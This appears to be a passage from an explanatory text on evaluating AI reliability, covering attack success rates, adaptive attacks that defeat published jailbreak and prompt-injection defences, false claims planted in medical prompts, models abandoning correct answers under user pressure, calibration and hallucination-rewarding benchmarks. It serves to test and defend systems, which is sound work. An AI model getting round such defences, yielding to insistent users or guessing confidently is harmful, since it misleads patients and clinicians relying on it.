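The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks, where an attack can mean a single attempt or a whole campaign against one target. If a tester tries 20 wordings against each of 50 refund rules and breaks 10 of the rules with one wording each, the rate is 1% per attempt (10 of 1,000) but 20% per rule (10 of 50). The rate per rule is more useful to the airline, because a customer who finds a wording that works can use it again.

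Small chances add up quickly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

After 300 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 95%. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the airline would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about one in 2,000 per attempt. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run about 6,000 attacks without a single success to support that claim, and the claim would cover only attacks like the ones in the test.

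Real attempts are rarely independent. For example, the 1% success rate could come from one rule in 100 that fails every time, while the other 99 always hold. Trying the same rule 100 times would then be no more likely to succeed than trying it once, but an attacker who tried each rule once would be certain to succeed. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better.

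Many medical evaluations take the questions that a system answers correctly and measure the share that it gets wrong under attack. This share, the attack success rate, excludes errors that the system would have made anyway. If a system gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and 500 of those 800 answers are still right under attack, the attack success rate is 300/800, or 37.5%.

Some evaluators report a system's worst score as well as its average. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios with deliberate complications such as missing or conflicting details. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had a lower average of 0.887 but never scored below 0.53.

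A minimum score depends on a single answer, so one grading mistake can change it, and it tends to fall as the test gets longer. GPT-5 graded the answers first, and people then checked about a tenth of them, including all the high-risk ones. Feier and colleagues, who work for the company John Snow Labs, found that the automatic grader gave too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step.

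### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

The easiest security test is to run a published list of known attacks. This test is weak because developers have usually seen the list and may have trained the system on those attacks or adjusted its instructions until they stopped working. If a system blocks 98 of 100 known attacks, the measured attack success rate is 2%, but a real attacker will use one of the two that work or invent another.

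An adaptive attack is designed for the system under test. The attacker tries an input, scores the response, keeps what worked best and uses it to write the next input. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used this method on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The results for nine of the defences were:

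| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filters suspicious text with a separate program | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filters suspicious text with a separate program | PIGuard | 71% |
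| Repeats the run with a different task and compares the actions | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

On a standard benchmark's fixed list of attacks, the attacks' success rate had been as low as 1% against the two defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. These figures were correct for that list, but it was a mistake to treat the list as a sample of what attackers would do.

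The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Still, it shows that a defence can withstand a good automated attack and fail against a person.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence secure. At best, an evaluator can try as hard as possible to break it and fail. They checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated search can find attacks that the grading program wrongly counts as successful. Their results can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested each defence with its original procedure and the procedures differed.

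### Objections about realism and cost

A developer could reply that few real attackers have so much time, computing power and information. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed ample resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and they did not study how hard it was. That difficulty matters to an operator. GCG, a well-known automated attack, sends the model about 256,000 queries to optimise one short piece of text. If a patient portal accepted 50 messages a day from each account, one account would need about 14 years to send that many.

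Limits on use protect less than this suggests, because an attacker can open several accounts or practise on a copy of the model elsewhere. Secrecy is also weak protection. Attackers who didn't know how MELON worked still succeeded 76% of the time. Security engineers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design, because a design is hard to keep secret for long and hard to replace once it leaks.

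The stronger objection is cost. Adaptive tests need skilled people, and a hospital can't hold a competition with 500 participants whenever its supplier updates the model. Nasr and colleagues accept that large-scale human testing is expensive, and encourage developers to make it easy for outsiders to test their defences by attacking them. A hospital could reasonably run a fixed list of attacks after every update, to catch defences that have stopped working, and pay for an adaptive test before it introduces the system or gives it new powers.

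Nasr and colleagues consider filters limited, but useful against unsophisticated attacks. Filters can also block harmless requests, and when attacks are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught, as with the hospital's alert for a rare illness. An evaluation of a filter should therefore report how many harmless requests it blocks, as well as how many attacks it misses.

### An adaptive attack on medical answers

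In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker called DAS to test medical language models. For each model, they took 100 questions it had answered correctly from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The attacker then had up to five rounds to get a wrong answer, and it had access to the model's earlier answers when choosing its next move.

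The attacker had six tools for changing the questions. It could add irrelevant details, add misleading cues, make a measurement physiologically impossible, add more wrong options, replace the right option with "None of the options are correct", or reverse the question, for instance by asking which treatment is not the best. In a typical model, 94% of the initially correct answers became wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest rate, at 69%.

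The 94% is the chance of at least one failure in up to five rounds. Five independent rounds would produce it if each had a 43% chance of a successful attack. Part of it could be ordinary inconsistency, since a model may also fail once in five tries at the same unaltered question. Asking each question five times unaltered would show how much the attacker added to the failure rate.

Several of the tools also change the correct answer. Reversing the question was the most effective, with an average success rate of 60%. Failing on a reversed question is a real mistake, but it doesn't show that the model gave up a correct answer under pressure, because the question is different. The altered tests also told models that more than one option could be correct. That instruction alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80%, and three models lost more than 35%.

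A second test used HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical cases with grading criteria written by doctors. The attacker could use only the irrelevant details, the misleading cues and the impossible measurements. It chose a criterion that the model had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, and tried to make the model fail it. It succeeded 76% of the time on average across the six models that had scored best on 192 cases. This is better evidence of fragility in clinical advice than the exam result, since the attacker could not reverse the question or remove the right option. Pan, Jian and colleagues suggest that high benchmark scores may reflect superficial memorisation, though a model could also fail these tests because it accepts whatever the user tells it.

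### False statements in medical records

In a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues tested that trust by giving language models texts that contained fabricated medical claims and asking whether the claims were correct. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, a repost of a comment from *The Lancet*, reports that the study used 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the institution that led the work, reports nine models and more than a million prompts and does not explain the difference.

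The texts came from three sources: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted it. The researchers presented each claim neutrally and in ten rhetorical styles, such as an appeal to popularity.

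Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims, reports these acceptance rates:

| Presentation of the false claim | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 32% |
| Attributed to a senior doctor | 35% |
| With a warning of worsening consequences | 34% |
| In a formal discharge note | 46% |
| In the style of a social media post | 9% |

Most of the other rhetorical styles made the models more sceptical. Results varied more between models than between styles. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while one small model, Gemma-3-4B, accepted up to 64%. Models with extra medical training often did worse than general ones.

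Naming a senior doctor raised acceptance of false claims by only 3 percentage points, although Science-Based Medicine emphasises the authority of a doctor's voice. The difference in acceptance between discharge notes and social media was much larger, but tone may not explain all of it. According to Mount Sinai, the social media material consisted of common myths, which a model may have seen debunked many times, whereas the researchers invented the errors in the notes. A cleaner test would put the same claim into both formats.

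The prompts also asked the models to look for errors. A doctor who asks for a summary of a discharge note gives no hint that the note may be wrong, so more errors might get through. On the other hand, the models had to accept or reject each claim and could not express doubt. The study didn't measure whether any patient would have been harmed.

A system can achieve a low acceptance rate for false statements by rejecting everything. When Omar and colleagues asked models whether a text contained a logical fallacy, the models wrongly found one in up to 62% of the plain prompts. A hospital that tests whether a system accepts false statements should therefore also include true ones and count how often the system rejects them.

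### Can one false sentence change a decision?

Accepting a false claim matters less if the system still gives the right advice. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how false claims affect the final answer. They collected 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five medical and academic datasets and had a language model write a plausible false sentence supporting each wrong option. In one example, a model switched from the right treatment for melanoma to a wrong one after it was given an invented threshold attributed to an authoritative source.

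The test covered 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in February or March 2026. Adding one false sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, was 51.5%. In about nine out of ten of these failures, the model chose the option that the false sentence supported, so the sentence had misled the model and not merely confused it.

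More accurate models were not always more resistant, and more reasoning before the answer did not always help:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Accuracy on original questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 74.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 81.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 83.1% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | 71.0% | 37.5% |
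| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Medium | 77.6% | 54.0% |

A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the most easily misled of the three. A Google model had written the false sentences, which might have put Google's models at a disadvantage. To check, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new false sentences for 600 questions, and Gemini was misled almost as often (63.0% instead of 63.8%).

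A system that resists one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. When Modi (2026) tested whether six consumer chatbots would produce health disinformation on request, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini showed substantial weaknesses. Yet attacks using false information in a patient's file succeeded 39.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with medium reasoning, so safeguards against writing falsehoods on request evidently don't prevent a model from accepting them as input.

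Success also depended on the source and type of the false claim. False sentences succeeded 69.5% of the time when they appeared to come from a guideline or other official document, 65.2% as plain statements, and 18.5% when presented as a patient's own belief. Invented exceptions to a rule (64.1%) and altered thresholds (60.9%) succeeded far more often than irrelevant but striking details (20.9%).

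In a second version, the prompt contained a true sentence for the right option and false ones for all the others. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as without any added sentences. As with misspelled words, many answers changed even though the average barely did. Of the originally correct answers, 18.7% became wrong, but new correct answers, helped by the true sentence, made up for them.

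Some failures in MedMisBench may not be the model's fault. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 test items and judged that the official answer was still right after the addition in 84.3% of them. In the rest, roughly one in six, the added sentence may have made another answer defensible. The panel also reviewed 89 model responses and found 34 (38%) that were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. This isn't the rate of serious harm across the benchmark, because the sample seems to have contained more failures than usual. About 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 70% of all Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers at high reasoning effort.

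Two precautions lowered the attack success rate. A warning that the added medical information might be false reduced it by 10 to 14 percentage points in three models. On very hard academic questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources cut the rate from 81.5% to 16.1%, though with the smaller Flash-Lite it was still 40.7%. Some of this improvement may come from the models finding published answers to the test questions, as agents did with GAIA.

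### A user who insists

Unlike a false sentence in a record, a user can keep arguing after the system answers. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long models keep their correct answers under such pressure. It used 700 questions from 39 subjects, including medicine and law, and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was right. Up to eight further messages then challenged that answer, for example by citing an expert, claiming that everyone disagrees, or appealing to emotion.

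The time to first inconsistency is the number of the first message that the model answers incorrectly. If a conversation ends after eight messages without a wrong answer, the researchers know only that the time is longer than eight. Leaving out such conversations, or treating them as failures at message eight, would make the model look weaker than it is. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients still alive when a study ends, accounts for them correctly.

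Its main quantity is the hazard, the chance of failing at a given message among the conversations that have lasted until then. Take 1,000 conversations, of which 200 fail at the first challenge and 80 at the second. The hazard is 200/1,000, or 20%, at the first and 80/800, or 10%, at the second. The share that survives both is

(1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) = 72%

The pattern of hazards can suggest a remedy. If nearly all failures come at the first challenge, the system gives in too easily, and limiting the length of conversations won't help. If the hazard rises with every message, a limit may help a great deal.

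Li and colleagues analysed 36,951 messages and replies from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. To measure how abruptly the user changed direction, they converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated its distance from the previous message. Large jumps between messages sharply raised the hazard of failure, but a large total of earlier jumps was, surprisingly, associated with a lower hazard.

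Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt after several shifts, but selection could also explain the result. A conversation can build up a large total shift only if it survives the earlier shifts, and the surviving conversations may be about questions the model knows well. A tester could separate the two explanations by assigning large or small shifts at random and comparing results on questions of the same difficulty.

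The researchers also turned one of their statistical models into a monitor. It flagged most failing conversations several messages before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alarms. The nine language models are now old, so an operator would have to refit the monitor to the model in use.

Every conversation in this study starts with a right answer, so a system that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. It would also keep a wrong answer after a doctor corrected it. MedMisBench has a similar weakness when it adds only a false sentence, since a system could score well by disregarding everything in the patient's file. Testers should pair each false challenge with a true one and report both how often the system abandons a right answer and how often it keeps a wrong one.

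### What attack results mean for ordinary errors

An attack success rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a hospital's answers will be wrong. For accidental falsehoods, such as outdated guidelines in a record, the extra error rate is approximately

share of cases with such a falsehood × share of answers normally right × attack success rate

If a system normally gets 80% of answers right and the attack success rate is 50%, misleading statements in 1 record in 200 add 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, or one more wrong answer per 500 cases. Misleading statements in 1 record in 10 add 4 points. The medical studies above measured the attack success rate, but a hospital would have to audit its own records to find what share of them contain misleading statements.

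The formula doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because the attackers decide how often they occur.

Results also carry over better to practice when the test resembles real work. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, a study of models that comply with illogical medical requests, argues that simple mistakes in a user's input could trigger the same behaviour. But a 2026 review of 33 robustness studies in medicine found that only a third clearly mimicked plausible clinical situations. A hospital should expect a discharge note with one wrong recommendation, but not an exam question that someone has reversed and given extra options. A high failure rate on such exam questions reveals more about how a model handles unfamiliar questions than about the risk to patients.

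Operators can also reduce the harm from attacks that succeed. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions as if it were an untrusted account, and enforcing the limits with separate software that the agent can't override. If the airline's chatbot can only propose refunds, and a separate program checks each one against the booking and the fare rules, a customer who gets the chatbot to propose an undeserved refund won't receive the money.

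## Can anyone tell in advance which answers will be wrong?

A hospital that can't prevent every error could still avoid much of the harm if it knew which answers to check. The warning can come from the system's stated confidence or from an outsider who knows which kinds of case the system handles badly. In the earlier example of the clinic's referral letters, an outsider could predict System A's errors from the handwriting, but only a signal from System B itself could have revealed its errors.

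### Three measures of confidence

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right in 80% of the cases to which it assigns a confidence of 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Princeton's *Methodology*, a guide to the metrics used by Rabanser and colleagues, sorts cases into ten equal-width bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

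ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on 60 cases and gets 42 of them (70%) right, and reports 50% confidence on another 40 and gets 20 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is the same AUC used for the illness models, applied here to answers.

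The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

The table compares two hypothetical systems that are both right in 80 of 100 cases.

| | Uniform system | Varied system |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80% on all 100 cases | 96% on 75 cases, 32% on 25 |
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 72 of the 75, 8 of the 25 |
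| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.083 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated, but the uniform system's confidence doesn't help find its 20 errors. In the varied system, 17 of the 20 errors are among the 25 low-confidence cases.

Pairing each of the varied system's 80 right answers with each of its 20 wrong ones gives 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 72 × 17 = 1,224 pairs. Another 352 pairs are ties, which count as half each. The AUROC is therefore (1,224 + 176) / 1,600 = 0.875.

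A system that states its confidence in round numbers produces many ties, so how a formula counts them matters. The formula on Princeton's website counts ties as half. The one printed by Rabanser and colleagues counts only pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence, so it would give the uniform system 0 instead of 0.5, and the varied system 0.765.

The Brier score also rewards honest reporting. If the true chance of being right is p and the stated confidence is c, the expected score is

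p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when c equals p, so overstating or understating the confidence always makes the expected score worse. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when c equals p. It shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, which is why the varied system scores better.

All three measures need enough cases and a correct answer key. A perfectly calibrated system that reports 80% confidence on each of 26 independent cases will have an ECE of about 0.06 on average, through chance alone. Wrong answer keys make good systems look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the airline tasks that contained errors, the agents' calibration improved markedly, because the faulty keys had marked some confident, correct solutions as failures. In the same study, calibration improved more than discrimination across model generations,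 and both were modestly worse on harder tasks.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. If the varied system passes its 25 low-confidence cases to a person, it makes 3 errors in the remaining 75, an error rate of 4% instead of 20%. The uniform system can't improve this way, because it would still get 20% of any 75 cases wrong on average.

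A system's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The table shows points on this curve for the two systems and for a hypothetical system with the same accuracy that is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. Where several cases tie at the confidence threshold, the figures are based on choosing at random which of them to answer.

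| Coverage | Uniform system | Varied system | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Princeton also summarizes the curve as one number, based on the area between the system's curve and the perfect one. A score of 0 means the ranking is no better than random, and 1 means it is perfect. The uniform system scores 0 and the varied system about 0.77.

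A hospital would start with the error rate it can accept, find the matching coverage on the curve, and check whether it has enough staff to handle the remaining cases. Referral helps only if the person does better than the system on the difficult cases. A doctor who gets 90% of the 25 referred cases right would reduce the total to between 5 and 6 errors per 100 patients, compared with 20 if the system decided every case.

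The 4% comes from only three errors, so the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%. A hospital that uses one set of cases to choose the threshold should measure the error rate on another set, because the chosen threshold may have done well on the first set partly by chance.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Suppose a diagnostic assistant assigns a probability to every possible diagnosis, and a hospital has 99 past cases in which it knows the right one. It can build sets with a 90% guarantee as follows:

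1. For each past case, subtract the probability of the right diagnosis from 1. A high score means that the right diagnosis came as a surprise to the model.
2. Rank the 99 scores and take the 90th lowest. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.85, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. However, a poor model produces longer lists, and a list of twenty diagnoses may include the right one but be too long to be useful.

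The 90% is an average over all patients, and it can hide large differences between groups of patients. Suppose half the patients get a list with one diagnosis, which is right 84% of the time, and the other half get longer lists that contain the right diagnosis 96% of the time. The guarantee still holds, but a hospital that acted automatically on every single-diagnosis list would be wrong in 16% of those cases.

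The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from past ones. Suppose 90% of the hospital's patients have typical symptoms and 10% have unusual ones. If the lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the typical patients and 45% of the unusual ones, they contain it for 90% of patients overall. If the hospital then opens a specialist clinic and the share of unusual patients rises to 40%, the overall figure falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%, although the software hasn't changed.

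Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that the order in which cases arrive carries no information. Hospital cases often don't meet this condition, for example during an epidemic, when each case makes similar ones more likely. Pan and colleagues note that dependence in streaming data breaks exchangeability. Recalibrating on recent cases helps with slow changes but always lags behind sudden ones.

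### Why models guess

These methods work only if a system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but language models often give definite answers to questions they can't answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model was asked three times and gave a different wrong date each time.

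Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, offered partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below an acceptable answer that contained fabrications.

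They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting points for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays only if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 points when t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points when t = 0.9.

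A hospital can use the same reasoning to set its own threshold. Let p be the probability that the system's answer is correct, r the loss from passing a case to a doctor, and e the loss from a wrong answer. The system should answer only when (1 − p)e is less than r, which means p > 1 − r/e. If the loss from a wrong answer is 20 times the loss from a referral, the threshold is 95%.

The published version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests how the scoring method affects a safeguard's apparent value. The researchers gave four models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

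| Model | Right, without safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 lost 7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 30 wrong ones. That trade-off is very good for most advisory uses, but it looks like a decline on an accuracy leaderboard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried, including zero. With no penalty, they told the models always to guess and had them choose the better of their two answers.

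Without the safeguard, all four models were still strongly overconfident. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero, so it would have scored higher by answering nothing.

This experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful. It doesn't show how much today's models guess because their developers pursued such scores. Measuring that would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a model that abstains sensibly when a test states the penalty may guess when a doctor asks a question without stating one.

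### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalises errors and instructs models to abstain if they aren't confident. The models work without search or other tools. The company Artificial Analysis built the benchmark, using software to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and engineering. One question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

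The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly or declined. GPT-5's rate was 81% at the benchmark's launch in November 2025. This means that when GPT-5 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time instead of abstaining or answering in part, not that 81% of all its answers were wrong.

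The table shows three models from the launch. Some of the figures are calculated from the published rates, and the third column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

More than half of the definite answers from both Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 were wrong, so a user who received one from Haiku had no more reason to believe it than one from GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues describe Haiku as more reliable than models of similar accuracy. It abstained far more often than GPT-5, and its hallucination rate was only 26%. That rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it can't answer correctly. A user who already has an answer needs to know what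 share of the model's answers are wrong.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues consider this a limitation of the score but a rare problem in practice, because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Results have improved quickly since then. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard rose from 33 in April 2026 to 44 by September, when GPT-6 Astra led. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third with a score of 20, which means it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

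In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and published *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on it for that reason, so the scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answers about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrongly. When Fable gives a definite answer, it is wrong roughly one time in 4, compared with one in 14 for Carbon.

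Fable would be the better choice if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon would be better if the harm were greater than that. This comparison covers only one set of instructions, and Fable might abstain more often if the prompt stated a higher penalty for wrong answers.

Some leaderboards have begun to change as Kalai and colleagues want. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main ranking of models now counts accuracy on this benchmark for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. For a model that is right on half the questions and abstains on nearly all the others, a right guess would raise the score about as much as a wrong one would lower it, so guessing would help only when the model's confidence was above about 50%.

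A grading program can also mark a valid answer as wrong, which makes a model look overconfident. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a test requiring an exact match may reject a correct answer because the key doesn't list that wording. Jackson and colleagues reduce this risk by having a language model compare meanings. They chose the grader that agreed most closely with human graders.

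### Questions that nobody could answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that an expert might know, but in practice a question may be impossible to answer as asked. A nurse might ask for a child's dose without giving the child's weight, or ask why a drug caused a symptom that it didn't cause. The system should then ask for the missing fact or correct the mistake, however much it knows.

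*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information, as well as matters of opinion. Among 20 leading models of the time, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average, and it got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers specifically train reasoning models on.

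One possible explanation is that reasoning models learn from problems that always have a solution, so they learn to keep going until they produce one. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly. If so, part of the remedy is to make models use information they already have, which should be easier than giving them new knowledge.

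Both studies date from mid-2025, so the 24% is not an estimate for current models. Higher scores on AA-Omniscience don't show that a model will notice missing information, because it can learn to decline obscure factual questions and still calculate a dose from a weight it has assumed. A hospital should test both obscure factual questions and cases with missing information, and include answerable versions of each to catch a system that abstains too readily.

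### Forecasting failure from the task

An outsider can predict failures without using the system's confidence. METR's time horizon is one simple such forecast, based on a single feature of the task. People make similar forecasts informally when they trust a system with easy work but check its answers on hard work.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested whether models make mistakes on the tasks people find difficult in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Tasks that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, made mistakes at every level of difficulty, and human checkers missed some of them at every level. Earlier models had often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while the larger, more heavily trained ones more often gave a plausible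 wrong answer. People checking answers to difficult questions frequently overlooked these errors.

Those models are now old, so the finding is most useful as a warning about how to choose which answers to check. A clinic that checks only the letters its staff find difficult assumes that the software is more likely to make errors in those letters.

A 2025 paper with the same lead author, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaces the single idea of difficulty with 18 scales, each describing one demand that a task makes, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge it requires. An automated procedure rates every task on all the scales, using written descriptions of each level. The researchers then record which tasks a model solves and train a statistical predictor to estimate the model's chance of success on a task from that task's ratings.

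Suppose a model nearly always solves problems that need a lot of reasoning but little specialised knowledge, and usually fails when the knowledge requirement is high. The predictor would then give it a high chance of success on a complicated staff rota and a low one on a question about a rare metabolic disease. An overall difficulty rating might have ranked the disease question as easier because it is much shorter.

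The researchers applied the method to 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. It forecast results on individual questions better than predictors that worked directly from the questions' wording, and its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not seen during training. Performance on unseen tasks matters most to a hospital, because its own questions will not be in any benchmark.

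The rarity of a fact can also help predict errors. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that a model trained only to predict text will make up arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, at a rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Later training and search tools can lower these rates. For a medical system, the theory is a reason for extra checks on details that few documents mention, such as the dose adjustment for a rare combination of diseases.

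Unlike stated confidence, a forecast from task features is available before the system runs, so an operator can send unsuitable cases straight to a person. But two cases with the same ratings receive the same forecast. If a model solves 70% of the questions with a certain profile, the forecast can't identify the other 30%, whereas a confidence score might. Both methods can also miss the same error, for instance when neither the predictor nor the model detects an unusual drug interaction in an otherwise ordinary question.

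### Unfamiliar and hostile inputs

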